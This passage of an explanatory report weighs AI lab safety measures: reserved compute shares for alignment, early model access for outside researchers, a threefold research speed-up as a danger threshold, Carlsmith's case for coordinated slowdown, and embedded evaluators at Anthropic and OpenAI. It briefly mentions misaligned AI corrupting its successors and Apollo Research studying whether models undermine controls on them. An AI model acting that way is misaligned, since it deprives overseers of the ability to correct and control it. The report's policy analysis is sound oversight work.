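To check whether the lab had followed the rule, outsiders would need to see which teams had used the model and what for, and to read a sample of the sessions, because release dates wouldn't show this. The lab would also have to define when the month begins, or it could start counting while the model was still in training and of little use. Safety staff would need clear limits on their work, since a better reward model for honesty might also make the next product more capable.

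### Fixed shares of compute

A lab that reserves a fixed share of its compute for safety gives up whatever its other teams would have done with the same chips. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, suggests a demanding share for labs whose AI is greatly speeding up their research, with more than twice as much inference compute going to solving alignment as to improving capabilities. In the 2,000-agent example, giving two-thirds of the agents to safety would make s about 7.7 and c about 1.4.

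The rule counts only the compute that runs models inside the company, not compute for training or for customers. If a lab uses a tenth of its chips for internal agents, and all those agents work on either alignment or capabilities, the rule guarantees alignment only about 7% of the lab's chips. This might be enough for research that needs a lot of thinking but not for research that needs large training runs.

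Forethought is less sure about this measure than about its others, partly because alignment work may be hard to separate from a lab's other work. Forethought would let a lab drop the commitment once experts agreed that alignment was permanently solved, or if the lab demonstrably risked falling behind a less cautious rival that spent a smaller fraction on alignment. A lab could use the second exception to avoid the commitment altogether unless someone outside the lab decides when it applies.

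The share of computing power a lab spends on safety is easier to check than the purpose of individual experiments, because the lab already has to schedule its chips and could record which project uses them. An auditor could add up the hours and inspect a sample of jobs to see whether projects labelled "alignment" were alignment work. Given OpenAI's experience, a useful pledge would specify the total used to calculate the share, require quarterly reports, and measure processing power so that old chips count for less than new ones.

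### Early access for outside researchers

Giving outside safety researchers a model before its release spreads the benefit of a lead beyond one company. In the break-even example, this made a lead worth up to 41 days of acceleration, compared with eight days when only the leader's staff had the model.

The computing cost would be modest. Anthropic's agents cost $22 an hour in the April alignment experiment. At that rate, 800 outside researchers could each run an agent for 200 hours a month for a total of about $3.5 million a month. A newer model might cost several times more, but a company that has just raised $81 billion could still afford it. The security risk is more serious. Each additional user adds an account that a thief might steal, and some researchers would need access to weights or training records that the lab guards closely.

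Outsiders can check this measure more easily than the others here, because they receive the access themselves. They can publish the date they got it, which version they used and what the lab wouldn't let them do. But access to test a model for a few weeks differs from access to use it for research, since someone who has to finish a safety test before launch may have no time to develop a better alignment method.

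### A threefold speed-up as a danger threshold

Forethought also proposes treating AI that could triple a lab's rate of software progress as dangerous in itself. Software progress means getting more capability from the same chips, through better algorithms, data, prompts or tools. If a lab had been halving the training compute needed for a given level of capability every 12 months, AI that could let it do so every four months would meet the threshold. After a year at the faster rate, the lab would need one eighth as much training compute for the same capability.

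Labs would have to act earlier, when the pace of progress doubles. The warning sign would be three years' worth of progress (at the 2020–23 pace) within 18 months if AI is plausibly the cause, or one year's worth within six months if AI is very likely the cause. Because progress might jump too suddenly for this to help, labs would also test whether new models can carry out AI research tasks alone.

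A lab that saw either sign would pause unless it had strong protections. These include security good enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights, safeguards that prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and a requirement that an outside organisation approve any decision to advance capabilities rapidly.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so Anthropic may already be close to the warning sign. The comparison is rough, because METR used a later baseline and measured the models' overall improvement, including any gains from extra chips. Still, if labs had adopted the proposal in 2025, Anthropic would now have to show either that it hadn't met the conditions or that its protections were good enough.

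This could be the most burdensome of the four measures, since a lab without the protections might have to stop for a long time just as its research was becoming most productive. It is also hard to check. Labs would measure their software progress every two months, but publishing those measurements could help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for its cuts to METR's assessment. A lab could also attribute a speed-up to hiring or better hardware, which is why Forethought wants regular staff surveys and experiments that compare people working with and without the new model.

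### The case for slowing down

All four measures can both direct labour to safety and slow capabilities research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on restraint that time matters even if AI does nearly all the alignment work. Agents still need time to run experiments, and people need time to decide whether to trust the results.

A lab can slow down alone by "burning a lead", or using its head start for safety work until rivals catch up. It could instead drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research. That would let it spend more of its resources on safety, but it would have weaker models to work with, and the remaining companies would go on creating the danger.

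Slowing down together would help more, and Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals can't do it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. AI may be different, because whoever wins an unsafe race can die along with everyone else. In Carlsmith's example, one country has a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, its rival has a 60% chance, and the risk falls to 10% if neither rushes.

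Suppose the country values a future under its own leadership at 1, one under its rival's at v, and extinction at 0. If it races alone, its expected value is 0.5. If both hold back and the resulting future is worth the average of the two, its expected value is 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Holding back is better if v is above about 0.11. So a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same unless it thinks a future under the rival is almost worthless. But if it expects the rival to race, racing makes sense for it too. A government that doesn't believe in the risk may race regardless.

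Delay also does harm, because people die every year of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation faces other threats in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, which he thinks is easy to achieve for at least the first few years. A year's delay should lower the risk much more if labs have most of their agents work on alignment than if the agents look for better training methods while the labs wait for the pause to end.

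International agreements would be hard to enforce because, although inspectors can look for large data centres, better algorithms let a secret project use fewer chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stopped and the secret project kept improving its algorithms at that rate, it could match them using a tenth of their compute in a little over two years. It could take less time if AI helped with the research, or more if a ban reduced research and experiments.

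Restarting safely is also difficult. To approve a new model, an international body might need to examine a country's most valuable technical secrets, and the body's staff could include a rival's spies. Carlsmith worries that enforcing restraint could concentrate power in one country or project, or let authoritarian states catch up. He still favours building the ability to slow down, and expects that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. But he rejects giving up technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

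### What the embedded evaluators can see

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies. At Anthropic, six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove some confidential details.

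Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing it. METR's staff may therefore be able to learn how the company divides its chips. But no result is public yet, because Anthropic dropped this check from METR's October assessment.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The last point matters most here, because an evaluator can report what share of compute goes to safety without many staff or any legal power, but it needs access that the company can't withdraw when the question becomes uncomfortable.

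OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, and their stated subjects don't include the division of research labour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

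Altman had promised evaluators access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both find the pilot more restrictive. Mowshowitz still welcomes it and considers the four organisations good choices. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refused its request for a breakdown of the company's research compute, Apollo could probably disclose the refusal.
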